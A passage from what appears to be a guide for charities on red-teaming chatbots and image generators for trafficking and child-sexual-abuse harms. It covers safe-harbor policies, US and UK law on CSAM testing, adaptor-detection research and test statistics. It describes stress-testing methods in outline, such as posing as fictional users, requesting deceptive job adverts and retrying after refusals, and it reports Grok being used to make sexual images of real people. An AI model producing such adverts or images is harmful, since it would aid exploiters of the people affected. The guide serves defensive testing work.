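X has also sued the Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that later tested ChatGPT with accounts of fictional 13-year-olds. CCDH had published research criticising X for leaving hateful and false posts online. It had scraped some of its data, which X's terms forbade. When it sued in July 2023, X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

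X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping, and had broken the CFAA by using a borrowed login for Brandwatch, a social media analysis tool. Because X did not sue for defamation, it never had to prove that the research was wrong. X also sued the European Climate Foundation, a non-profit it accused of supplying the login. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

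The Knight First Amendment Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF were among the groups that filed a brief supporting CCDH. They argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or to collect damages based only on harm to their reputation.

On 25 March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He dismissed the contract claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly end lawsuits that target speech on public issues. He reasoned that advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, not how it collected the data, so X could not recover the lost revenue through a contract claim. X's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act failed because the money it spent investigating was not the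 kind of technical loss the law covers.

X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments around the end of September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the two non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had emerged by early December.

CCDH won within eight months of being sued but was still defending itself more than three years later. A charity with five employees might not survive such a long legal fight. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Breyer, developers in California will have little to gain from suing over an accurate report. If the court revives the contract claim, a developer could seek damages from a charity without disputing any of its findings. The comparison with AI testing isn't exact, because CCDH collected other people's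 posts, while a chatbot tester records answers to their own questions, which probably favours the tester.

### The 2024 campaign for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues released their proposal with an open letter, already signed by more than 100 AI researchers, asking AI companies to protect good-faith research. They compared seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked what access each gave outsiders, whether it had a bounty or a safe harbor, and whether it explained its enforcement decisions and heard appeals. According to Stanford HAI's later summary in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

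Several developers had already promised not to pursue security researchers, but those promises covered problems such as unauthorised access to accounts and did not protect someone who got a chatbot to write hate speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute post that accompanied the letter named two partial exceptions. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if the tester disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper. The wording left it unclear whether a charity's work would count as academic, but OpenAI's response suggests that companies will sometimes change these policies if somebody asks.

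The gaps also affected what people chose to study. Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting, and that uncertainty gave researchers a reason to choose milder subjects or to test text rather than images. Their evidence came from informal conversations among themselves and colleagues, which they acknowledged left out people too worried to do such research at all, so the deterrent effect could be larger than they observed.

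The same researchers tried to interest the US government. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research.

### What developers promise now

As of late 2026, the main developers still protect people who test for security flaws much more than people who test for harmful answers. If a child-protection charity tests whether a chatbot will advise an adult on how to groom a child for abuse, whether it has any protection from lawsuits or account bans depends on the company, even if the charity asks only for text and uses invented people.

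OpenAI has made the more useful promise. In a 2024 version of its bounty rules, it promised to "provide Safe Harbor protection" for research on "model issues" that followed its policy, although it would not normally pay for such reports. Testing whether a model gives grooming advice seems to qualify. OpenAI's other policies are less encouraging. In its general disclosure policy, it invites good-faith hackers to help maintain security and privacy. Its policy on cataloguing software vulnerabilities excludes model behaviour, jailbreaks and ways around its content rules. When OpenAI announced its safety bounty, it made no promise to refrain from suing or banning testers. The charity should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing whether the 2024 promise still applies to the charity's project.

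Anthropic offers less protection, because its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, is for security researchers. The rules of its bounty for security flaws exclude harmful content and jailbreaks. Anthropic welcomes reports about them at a separate email address, but inviting reports does not protect the person who ran the test. The company also makes the final decision about who is acting in good faith. It presumes good faith in anyone who follows the policy, but a charity testing whether a model gives grooming advice would be outside the policy's scope and could not count on that presumption.

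Google took a similar approach when it opened a bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. It excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, and asked people to report them through the product's feedback button.

OpenAI and Anthropic allow testers in their private bounties to attack safeguards but restrict what they can say about the work. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, every participant must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may reveal only certain facts, such as the programme's existence. OpenAI also requires one for its biology bounty. These terms may make sense for biological weapons, but they suit a charity that wants to warn the public about job adverts poorly.

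#### A standard promise for companies to adopt

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if somebody else brings a claim against them. The news site CyberScoop reported that HackerOne meant it to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as ordinary security research.

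HackerOne's model promise is the best published one for a charity to show a developer, but it has two weaknesses. First, it defines good-faith research as work that primarily promotes the safety of an AI system or of "those who use such AI system". This may not cover research to protect a woman who answers a false advert written by a chatbot she has never used. The charity could argue that a chatbot which helps traffickers is itself unsafe, but it would be better for the definition to include people whom the system affects. Second, the promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a small firm builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the charity might need permission from both companies.

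Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but customers don't automatically adopt the safe harbor. A charity should check the particular programme's rules for it and not assume protection because HackerOne hosts the page.

### What a usable safe harbor must contain

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of independent audits for the most advanced AI developers. It recommends that policymakers and developers both adopt a conditional safe harbor for good-faith safety research and auditing, and notes that developers could make the necessary promises without waiting for legislation. Much of the proposal would help a charity, though it is designed mainly for professional auditors.

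| | What a small charity needs | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any answer that helps an exploiter or fails a victim, whether or not a security flaw caused it | Good-faith safety testing, with channels for reporting a wide range of harms |
| Conduct rules | A short public list that a charity can follow without security staff | Established best practices, perhaps those of a new body that oversees auditors |
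| Legal protection | No claims for breach of terms, computer misuse or circumvention | Protection from claims that might otherwise apply to authorised testing |
| Accounts | No ban for testing within the rules, and quick restoration after a mistake | Protection from suspension for legitimate assessment |
| Retaliation | No loss of credits, partnerships or funding because of a critical report | A promise not to retaliate against researchers who identify vulnerabilities |
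| Publication | The developer may comment and ask for a short delay, but cannot refuse | Responsible disclosure, with no express ban on a veto |
| Who is covered | Staff, volunteers, survivors and partner organisations working under the charity's direction | Researchers and auditors who meet the conditions |

The conduct rules need the most care because a developer can make a generous promise worthless by attaching conditions that nobody can meet. Longpre and colleagues suggested reasonable rules, under which testers stay within the agreed systems, avoid disrupting them, report flaws promptly and respect other people's privacy. Testers who come across someone's personal data stop, tell the company and delete their copies. The charity could add that its testers will use invented people and will never post an advert or send a message that the chatbot wrote. A caseworker could learn to follow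 these rules in an afternoon. Best practices for auditors may cost as much to meet as accreditation, and that expense is reasonable for someone handling a company's secrets but not for someone using a public chatbot.

The promise should also expressly authorise the testing, because a developer that has authorised someone's access will find it hard to accuse them of computer misuse. Longpre and colleagues drafted a model promise that does this. It also waives any terms of use that would prohibit the research, and commits the company to confirming that a tester acted in good faith if somebody else sues. It would help to add that if the developer changes its policy, the old version continues to protect tests that have already begun.

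Testers in computer security usually give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they reveal the details, so the company can delay publication but can't block it. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to be able to publish critical findings without fear, but don't explicitly prevent a developer from making its approval a condition of protection. For audits, they suggest that an arbitrator or a standards body settle disagreements about what to remove from a report. A safe harbor for charities should state that they don't need the developer's approval to publish any finding.

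A volunteer who tests from a personal account has accepted the developer's terms, so the developer could ban or sue that person directly. The charity should instead open the accounts in its own name, give each volunteer written instructions and agree in advance to pay for a lawyer if one is needed. The developer should then extend its promise not to ban or sue to anyone who follows those instructions. The promise should also cover partners and funders, since X sued a foundation as well as the group that had published the research. Nobody should need a university post to qualify.

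Brundage and colleagues worry about a "liability gap", in which an auditor approves a dangerous system, the system hurts someone, and a badly written safe harbor leaves the victim with nobody to sue. They also recognise the danger that auditors who face enormous claims will refuse to examine the riskiest systems. A safe harbor for the charity is less likely to create a liability gap, because the charity doesn't certify that anything is safe. Even so, it should only limit claims by the developer. If a volunteer carelessly posted a test advert and a jobseeker paid a fee to the address in it, the jobseeker should still be able to sue the charity.

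### Would a safe harbor shelter misusers?

Developers reasonably fear that traffickers will claim to be researchers, but no one has proposed blanket immunity. Brundage and colleagues reject it and would make testers show that they had followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues would also judge conduct afterwards, and their safe harbor would leave criminal law unchanged. A trafficker who recruited someone with an advert written by a chatbot would have broken the rules by using it, even if his notes described the work as research. He would face the same police investigation as he would without a safe harbor, and the risk of a lawsuit for breach of contract probably never worried him much.

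Protecting accounts is riskier, because bans do inconvenience traffickers. Longpre and colleagues admitted that it is hard to separate researchers from malicious users without significant cost to the developer, and the developer of a popular chatbot could receive thousands of false claims. The developer should therefore keep its power to suspend an account first, as in the four-tier scheme. Where no register exists, it could ask the tester for a dated plan written before the test. A real charity can send one within minutes. A trafficker could forge one, but opening another account with a new email address would be easier.

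The harder cases will involve honest people who make mistakes. An inexperienced tester might publish the exact wording that defeats a safeguard, or use a real woman's name in a threatening message. When companies and researchers disagree about whether security research was done in good faith, HackerOne advises them to look to common best practices. Testing for trafficking has few such practices yet, so the two sides could sincerely disagree. A safe harbor could require a tester to correct a first, minor mistake, and withdraw protection from anyone who hurts a real person or repeats the mistake after a warning. As with suspensions, someone other than the developer should decide which case applies.

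## Testing for material that is illegal to create

A charity that gets a chatbot to write a false job advert as a test can delete the text, but one that gets an image generator to produce CSAM has made an illegal image, and its good intentions may not be a defence. Criminal law usually separates what people mean to do from why they do it, and a tester means to get the image just as an offender does. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the person's purpose and even if the attempt fails, so a test can be a crime even when the generator passes it.

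Testers therefore cannot use the usual method for one of the harms that child-protection charities most want to prevent. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets websites to remove it. It identified 3,443 AI-generated CSAM videos in 2025, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). The government gives the increase as 26,385%, which is so high because the IWF had found only about 13 the year before. IWF analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category. They also found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found more AI-generated images than in all of 2025.

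American figures have also risen sharply. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the US, received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025, the last figure according to Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. These figures count reports, not images or victims. Companies also have to report material they find while testing or training models, so better reporting could explain part of the rise.

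### The American position

US federal law bans photographs of real child abuse, computer-generated images that look like a real child in a sexual situation, pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and obscene images of child abuse even if the child never existed. It is a crime to produce, receive, distribute or possess any of these images, or to attempt to. Producing one of the obscene images carries at least five years in prison.

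The Supreme Court has long held that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but this narrow protection doesn't help testers, because a red teamer who gets a generator to make an image has produced it. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that protection to dismiss a possession charge against a man whom prosecutors accused of making obscene images of children with an image generator. The government appealed the dismissal. The judge let the charge of producing the images stand.

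Federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, and let nobody else see them. This might help a tester whose harmless request unexpectedly produced an illegal image, but it wouldn't help one who asked for the image. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found no federal protection for companies or researchers who want to test whether a model can produce CSAM.

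In a 2025 report, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University found that legal risk was holding back CSAM red teaming at the companies that build mainstream models. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that offenders don't face the same limits. Meta, Microsoft, the model-sharing site CivitAI and others had nevertheless committed in 2024 to principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few of them talk publicly about what they do. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not describe how. If a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tests discreetly or hardly tests at all.

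Thorn specialises in combating child sexual abuse, but legal uncertainty still limits its red teaming, and a small charity has even more reason to be careful. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said that it would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners with authority to store and review CSAM, which slows the work. According to Mithani, NCMEC is the only group with federal authorisation to handle the material.

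Filtering training data doesn't remove the need for testing. A team that includes Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has studied the effect of filtering out most of the training images of a particular subject, such as children. In preliminary results, the team removed about 94% of the images of children and could still get the model to produce a child wearing glasses. The direct way to check whether a filter prevents a model from producing CSAM is to try to generate it, which is illegal.

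#### Pfefferkorn's safe harbor

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow law that would let AI companies red team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep the material behind their reports to NCMEC for a year. The REPORT Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

Other routes might be quicker but would give weaker protection. The Department of Justice could publish a letter reassuring testers, much as it changed its policy on security research in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for more than a few companies. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing in its own CSAM law, but it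 doesn't protect testers from federal charges.

The main objection is that offenders could pose as testers to make CSAM with impunity. This is a more serious worry than traffickers posing as chatbot testers, because the output itself is what the offender wants, whereas a trafficker gains little from a job advert he could have written himself. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would exclude most impostors, but also every charity without a contract. The developer would choose the testers and could require them to stay silent. Models might become safer, but the public would have no independent evidence of it. Congress could instead let NCMEC or the Department of Justice approve outside organisations, which would deal with impostors without letting developers choose the testers.

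Congress does not appear to have acted. Pfefferkorn told Mithani in 2025 that some people on Capitol Hill saw protection for red teaming as a favor to Big Tech, which they wanted to punish. After users got xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, she called for immediate hearings and a safe harbor in a *New York Times* article, according to Newser. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes another passage from her article, which argues that current law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. In July 2026, Zewe still described generating CSAM as illegal in the US for any purpose.

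Some companies are also lobbying the states. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks them to create a safe harbor for good-faith efforts to prevent CSAM and to clarify when an attempt is a crime. States would need to do both together. A clearer law on attempts would help prosecutors charge offenders whose requests a model refused, but without a safe harbor it would also make testers easier to charge.

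### The UK's technology testing defence

The UK lets ministers decide who may test. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. The testers could examine a tool apparently built to make illegal material, or check whether an ordinary product could make it.

Section 112 lists the crimes. For CSAM, they include making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children. For extreme pornography, meaning explicit and realistic images of acts such as life-threatening violence or sex with an animal, the crime is possession. For NCII, they include creating, requesting and sharing intimate images of adults. These NCII offences are under the law of England and Wales, and the list for Scotland has only one NCII offence, which is disclosing intimate images. Ministers can add or remove crimes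 through further regulations.

The bill's power originally covered only tools for generating CSAM, but the government widened it in November 2025. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for such material or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so they couldn't find out when their safeguards failed. English law already had a defence for someone who needs to make an indecent image of a child to prevent or investigate crime. But that person has to prove the need in court after being charged, and few testers would want to rely on it.

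Before the new defence can take effect, ministers must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish governments on matters those governments control, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The Secretary of State can then authorise testers, attach conditions and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. The regulations can let ministers change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can make it a crime to break a condition, with a fine as the maximum penalty. A tester who went well outside the authorisation would presumably also lose the defence and could face prosecution for the original offence.

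Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence. Nobody can use it until regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that person or organisation. The government's factsheet of May 2026 refers to permitting "relevant organisations" to test but names none. A charity should ask the Home Office whether the regulations are in force, and should not start testing until it holds a written authorisation in its own name.

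Even then, the authorisation would protect the charity only from prosecution for the listed crimes. The developer could still close the charity's account for breaking the terms of use. American companies have to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC, so a developer might report the charity before anyone had checked its authorisation. A British minister's permission also has no force under US law, which could matter if the charity tested a product that runs on American servers. The charity would be safer if it got the developer's agreement, or tested a downloaded model on a secure computer in the UK.

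The developer has its own legal worries, since the image may exist on its servers. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* that people who provide a generative model, including researchers, can face legal risk themselves. The team is German, and one member works for Bavaria's central office for prosecuting cybercrime. A charity that offers its own chatbot or image tool to the public should take the same legal advice as a company.

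The list of crimes in section 112 also has a gap. Since 29 June it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for creating intimate images of people, and the list does not include this offence. A tester who retrained a model to find out how easily someone could turn it into such a tool would have to rely on the offence's own defences, one of which covers work to prevent or investigate crime.

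#### Ministers as gatekeepers

The British plan has one important advantage over Pfefferkorn's for independent testers: ministers can authorise a charity that no developer has hired. When they announced the plan in November 2025, they mentioned the IWF as a possible tester. The IWF is an easy choice because its analysts already examine CSAM for their work and it has suitable security.

Other charities would depend on the minister's goodwill. Section 111 does not require ministers to publish criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons or provide an appeal. A rejected charity could ask a court to review the decision, but most couldn't afford to. A government hoping for investment from an AI company might prefer not to authorise one of that company's critics, and it could leave the application unanswered.

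Parliament votes on the regulations but not on who receives an authorisation. The government defends this by calling the choice of testers "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and arguing that ministers need to be able to replace testers quickly. This is reasonable, because Members of Parliament are poorly placed to judge a charity's computer security, and a public debate about every applicant would be slow and could become political.

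The more serious omission is an independent check on the minister. The regulations could provide one by setting time limits, requiring reasons and letting someone outside the department hear appeals, as in the four-tier scheme. They could also require the government to publish the names of the organisations it authorises and the number it rejects. Fees are limited to recovering costs, but inspecting a secure testing room could cost more than a small charity can spend, so ministers should waive fees for charities.

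Some charities want testing to be compulsory. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the government's plan when it was announced but argued that developers should have a legal duty to use the defence. The companies least interested in safety are the least likely to apply for permission, so a voluntary scheme will probably miss the worst products. Ministers would have to bring the defence into effect before imposing a duty, because Parliament can hardly order companies to do something that is still a crime. A duty would also leave developers testing their own products, unless outsiders could check the results.

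### Looking for the capability without making an image

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a way to test some image models for CSAM without producing a picture. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, designed it for websites where people share adaptors, which are small files that specialise a larger image model, for example to imitate watercolours. They studied a common type called a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheap to make and easy to share. Offenders use LoRAs to specialise models in CSAM, sometimes of a particular child.

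An image generator usually starts with random noise, like television static, and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The researchers load an adaptor into the model, feed in random noise with no prompt, and record the activity in the model's inner layers at each step. They never turn the result into an image. They repeat this with hundreds of noise samples and average the readings to get a numerical profile of how the adaptor changes the model. A simple statistical classifier then compares this profile with those of adaptors whose purpose the researchers know. They call the method Gaussian probing, after the bell-shaped distribution from which they draw the noise.

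They could have searched for inputs that gave a clearer signal than random noise. They decided against it because the search might have led to inputs that would generate CSAM, and the law might treat the search itself as evidence of intent.

#### How well it works

The researchers tested three models, with 18, 34 and 74 CSAM adaptors respectively. They never possessed these adaptors, which stayed with organisations legally authorised to hold them. For comparison, they collected around 1,000 other adaptors from CivitAI, some trained on ordinary pictures and some on adult pornography. Gaussian probing identified all 126 CSAM adaptors. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary ones on the first two models and about 4% on the third, FLUX. Because of computing and security constraints, the researchers used only four noise samples for each FLUX adaptor, compared with 512 for each of the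 others, which may have made the FLUX results worse.

MIT's announcement described the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying the CSAM adaptors. That is true of this sample, but the figure doesn't count false alarms, and the sample is small. A method that missed one adaptor in ten would still catch all 18 in the smallest group about 15 percent of the time. The 74 FLUX adaptors are much stronger evidence. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that their results don't show near-perfect detection in real use.

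False alarms would be a bigger problem on a busy website. CivitAI has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of LoRAs in one month. If a site screened 100,000 harmless adaptors and wrongly flagged 1% of them, its staff would have 1,000 to review, or 4,000 at 4%. The staff couldn't settle a doubtful case by generating a picture, because that might be a crime. Some apparent false alarms may also be correct, as the researchers suspect, but haven't established, that a few of the adaptors they classed as adult pornography involved CSAM.

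Gaussian probing seems hard to fool in one respect. The researchers took adaptors for adult pornography and for ordinary pictures and changed the size of the numbers in them without changing what the adaptors did, as an offender might to avoid detection. A simpler method, which used only the adaptors' raw numbers, became noticeably worse at telling the two kinds apart, while Gaussian probing did slightly better than before. The researchers tried only this disguise and called for research into others.

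The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried an approach that doesn't run the model. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) use the strongest change that an adaptor makes to the model's weights as a fingerprint. Because they couldn't study CSAM directly, they trained harmless adaptors on synthetic faces of children, young people and adults. Their classifier distinguished the three age groups with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also made no confident mistakes on 627 adaptors that had nothing to do with age.

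Some adaptors show what they have learned only when the user types a secret word. When the researchers hid age this way, the score fell to 0.83 overall but was still 0.96 for children. Such adaptors seem to be rare. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 adaptors on a large hosting site, and only 21% came with detailed training records. Of those, 22 showed the full pattern the team associated with a secret word. Because the records can be false or missing, the researchers wanted a test that doesn't depend on them.

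Their test is further from practical use than MIT's. A classifier that recognises children's faces might flag an adaptor that a parent had trained on family photographs, and nobody has shown that it can distinguish innocent pictures of children from abuse. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't guarantee the test will work on real CSAM adaptors. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the test, and withheld the details.

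#### What a charity can do with it

A charity couldn't use either method to find out whether ChatGPT or Grok can produce CSAM, because both need access to the model's internals. Both are also designed to detect adaptors that someone has trained for a purpose. MIT's team does not yet know whether Gaussian probing can detect the same ability in a model that nobody has specialised. A charity also couldn't build a CSAM classifier alone, because training one requires known CSAM adaptors.

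Section 72 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool built or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. It had not come into force by August 2026. Once it does, a charity that downloads a suspicious adaptor to examine it might need to prove that it was helping to prevent or investigate crime, even if it never generates an image.

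Most charities would do better to press adaptor-hosting websites to use these methods. Thorn expects to work with organisations that want to deploy Gaussian probing. Without handling any adaptors itself, a charity could ask each large site whether it screens new uploads, how many it removes and who reviews the doubtful ones.

### Lawful substitutes and accidents

In July 2026, the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, published *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*. The guidance recommends that companies test lawful content and behaviour that resemble the illegal kind. Child-safety specialists and lawyers should decide together which risks a team can test directly and which need a substitute. The Tech Coalition admits that using substitutes limits what testing can reveal. A model that passes a lawful test may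 still fail the illegal one, and the legal risk grows as a test gets closer to the illegal content or behaviour.

A good alternative for charities is to test how chatbots respond to victims and their parents, which requires no illegal material. A tester could pose as a 14-year-old whom a stranger is blackmailing with a nude photograph, without sending or requesting any picture. The chatbot should explain that the child is not to blame, advise against paying, and suggest an adult or service that can help. Other tests could check whether the chatbot recognises grooming when a child describes it as a friendship, and whether it tells a parent how to report an image without forwarding it.

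Testing for text carries less legal risk than testing for images, but it still carries some. If a British charity tests whether a chatbot will advise an adult on how to groom a child, and it does, saving the transcript could be a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, where it is illegal to possess advice on sexually abusing children. The charity would have a defence if it could prove a legitimate reason for keeping the transcript. Research to protect children ought to qualify, but the charity should first get a lawyer's written opinion, keep as little as possible and restrict who can open it. Section 75 of the new Act will extend the offence to advice on creating CSAM when it comes into force. US law on CSAM deals with images, but obscenity law can cover written stories, so American testers shouldn't ask for sexual fiction about children.

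A harmless request can still produce an illegal image. The Tech Coalition advises companies to agree beforehand on how they will respond, and a charity that tests any image generator needs a similar plan. The tester should stop at once and should not copy the image, take a screenshot or show it to a colleague. The charity should then call its lawyer and report the image to NCMEC or the police in the US, or to the IWF or the police in the UK. It can write down the time, the account and the harmless prompt without describing the image. The tester will also need the aftercare that the team has arranged.

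The Tech Coalition has made a standard form for companies that report AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC. The form shows that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind, so the police don't waste time looking for them. A charity should include the same information in its own report. Doing so won't protect it from prosecution, but a prompt and candid report would help show that it had not wanted the image.

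The Tech Coalition's guidance also warns against judging companies by how many failures they report. Its example is 500 harmful outputs, which would mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million. A company that tests more thoroughly will also find more failures. The Tech Coalition represents companies, which naturally prefer that readers not focus on large failure counts, but it is right about this. A charity that quotes a developer's results should ask how many attempts it made and what it counted as a failure, and be suspicious if the developer won't answer.

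### What charities may do in each country

The table describes the general position in late 2026. A charity should take legal advice before any test that could produce a sexual image or advice on abusing a child.

| Activity | US charity | UK charity |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a chatbot for help while posing as a child or parent, in text only | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Test whether a chatbot gives advice that would help an abuser, and save the answer | Generally lawful if it involves no images or obscene stories | Risky in England, Wales and Northern Ireland unless the charity can prove a legitimate reason for keeping the answer |
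| Try to get an image generator to produce CSAM | Illegal, even if the generator refuses, and no federal body offers permission | Illegal unless the charity holds an authorisation under regulations made by ministers |
| Test for extreme pornography involving adults | Obscenity law may apply, so take advice first | Possessing the image is illegal without an authorisation |
| Test for intimate images of adults | Federal law targets publishing them or threatening to, but state laws vary | In England and Wales, creating or requesting one of a real adult is illegal without that person's consent, unless an authorisation covers it |
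| Examine a suspected CSAM adaptor without making an image | Leave possession to an organisation with legal authority | The same, especially once section 72 is in force |
| Deal with an illegal image that appears by accident | Stop, share nothing, call a lawyer and report it to NCMEC or the police | Stop, share nothing, call a lawyer and report it to the IWF or the police |

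## Running the tests and judging the results

The charity can start testing once it has its scenarios, accounts and lawyer's advice. If a tester asks the chatbot for the deceptive hotel advert once and gets it, the developer can call the result a fluke. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the chatbot may refuse the same request when a journalist tries it the next day. To show how often the chatbot fails, the charity has to make many requests, vary them, and judge all the answers by one rule.

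### Preparing the test

A deceptive job advert can look just like an honest one, so unless the request reveals the deception, testers can't tell whether the chatbot would help traffickers or only honest employers. In some scenarios, the user could admit that the job doesn't exist. In others, the signs could be weaker, such as an employer's plan to hold the recruits' passports. The charity should report the two groups separately, because refusing a user who admits the deception is much easier than noticing a hint.

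The team should write its scoring rule before anyone sees an answer. For adverts, it might count an answer as harmful if a trafficker could post it after changing only the names and contact details. The rule should also cover warnings. An advert with a warning still counts as harmful, because the trafficker will delete the warning. A warning in advice to a teenager is different, because the teenager may heed it. If the chatbot refuses, the tester may try again a fixed number of times, but the team should count those answers separately from answers to the opening request.

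The team can test the rule on a few practice scenarios that it leaves out of the final count. It should then send a dated copy of the rule to someone outside the team, such as its lawyer, so that it can later prove it didn't change the rule to suit the results.

The charity has already paired exploiters' requests with victims'. It should add harmless control requests, such as one from a real employer who pays properly and wants to recruit hotel staff abroad, to show whether the chatbot refuses too much. False alarms are a known problem with language models. In *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) tested whether six popular models tended to find nonexistent risks in human conversations.

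For each conversation, the charity should save:

- the exact request and the full answer
- the date, time, country and language
- the product, the subscription and the model version, if the product shows one
- the age on the account and any memory or personalisation settings
- for tests through the API, the model's exact name, any standing instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is

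Each run should start in a new conversation with the memory feature off, because details from earlier chats could affect the answer. The charity should mix harmful and control requests in random order and finish within a few days. If it ran all the harmful requests in March and all the controls in April, the effect of a system update in between could be mistaken for a difference between the two kinds of request.

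Two raters should then read every answer without knowing what the other decided. Suppose they read 200 answers. Both mark the same ten as harmful, and each marks three more that the other considers safe, so they agree on 97% of the answers. Because harmful answers are rare, two people who assigned the same number of "harmful" labels at random would still agree about 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.75 here, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to continue. A third person settles the six disputes and finds two of the answers harmful, which makes 12 in all. If kappa had been much lower, the team should have rewritten the rule and rated everything again.

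### What 12 harmful answers in 200 can show

Twelve harmful answers in 200 runs is a rate of 6%. If the charity repeated the exercise, it might get 8 or 17 by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 12 in 200, the interval is about 3.5% to 10%, provided the runs are independent.

They probably aren't. Suppose the charity wrote 20 scenarios and ran each ten times. One scenario produced six harmful answers, three others produced two each, and the remaining 16 produced none. Answers to the same scenario clearly resemble each other, and in this example the correlation between them is about 0.3. The tenth answer to a scenario therefore adds less information than the first answer to a new one. A standard formula adjusts for this:

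effective sample = total runs ÷ (1 + (repeats per scenario − 1) × correlation)

The charity's effective sample size is 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54. The best estimate of the failure rate is still 6%, but the interval now runs from about 2% to 16%, so the charity can't tell whether the chatbot fails on one request in 50 or one in six.

It could have learned more from the same amount of work. The table shows four ways of dividing 200 runs, assuming the same correlation and the same 12 harmful answers.

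| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 54 | 2% to 16% |
| 50 | 4 | 105 | 3% to 12% |
| 100 | 2 | 154 | 3% to 11% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5% to 10% |

Extra repeats soon stop helping. With only 20 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample cannot exceed 67, however many times the charity runs each scenario. The charity still needs some repeats to show the developer which requests always fail and which fail only occasionally. Beyond that, a caseworker with spare time will add more by writing new scenarios than by repeating old ones.

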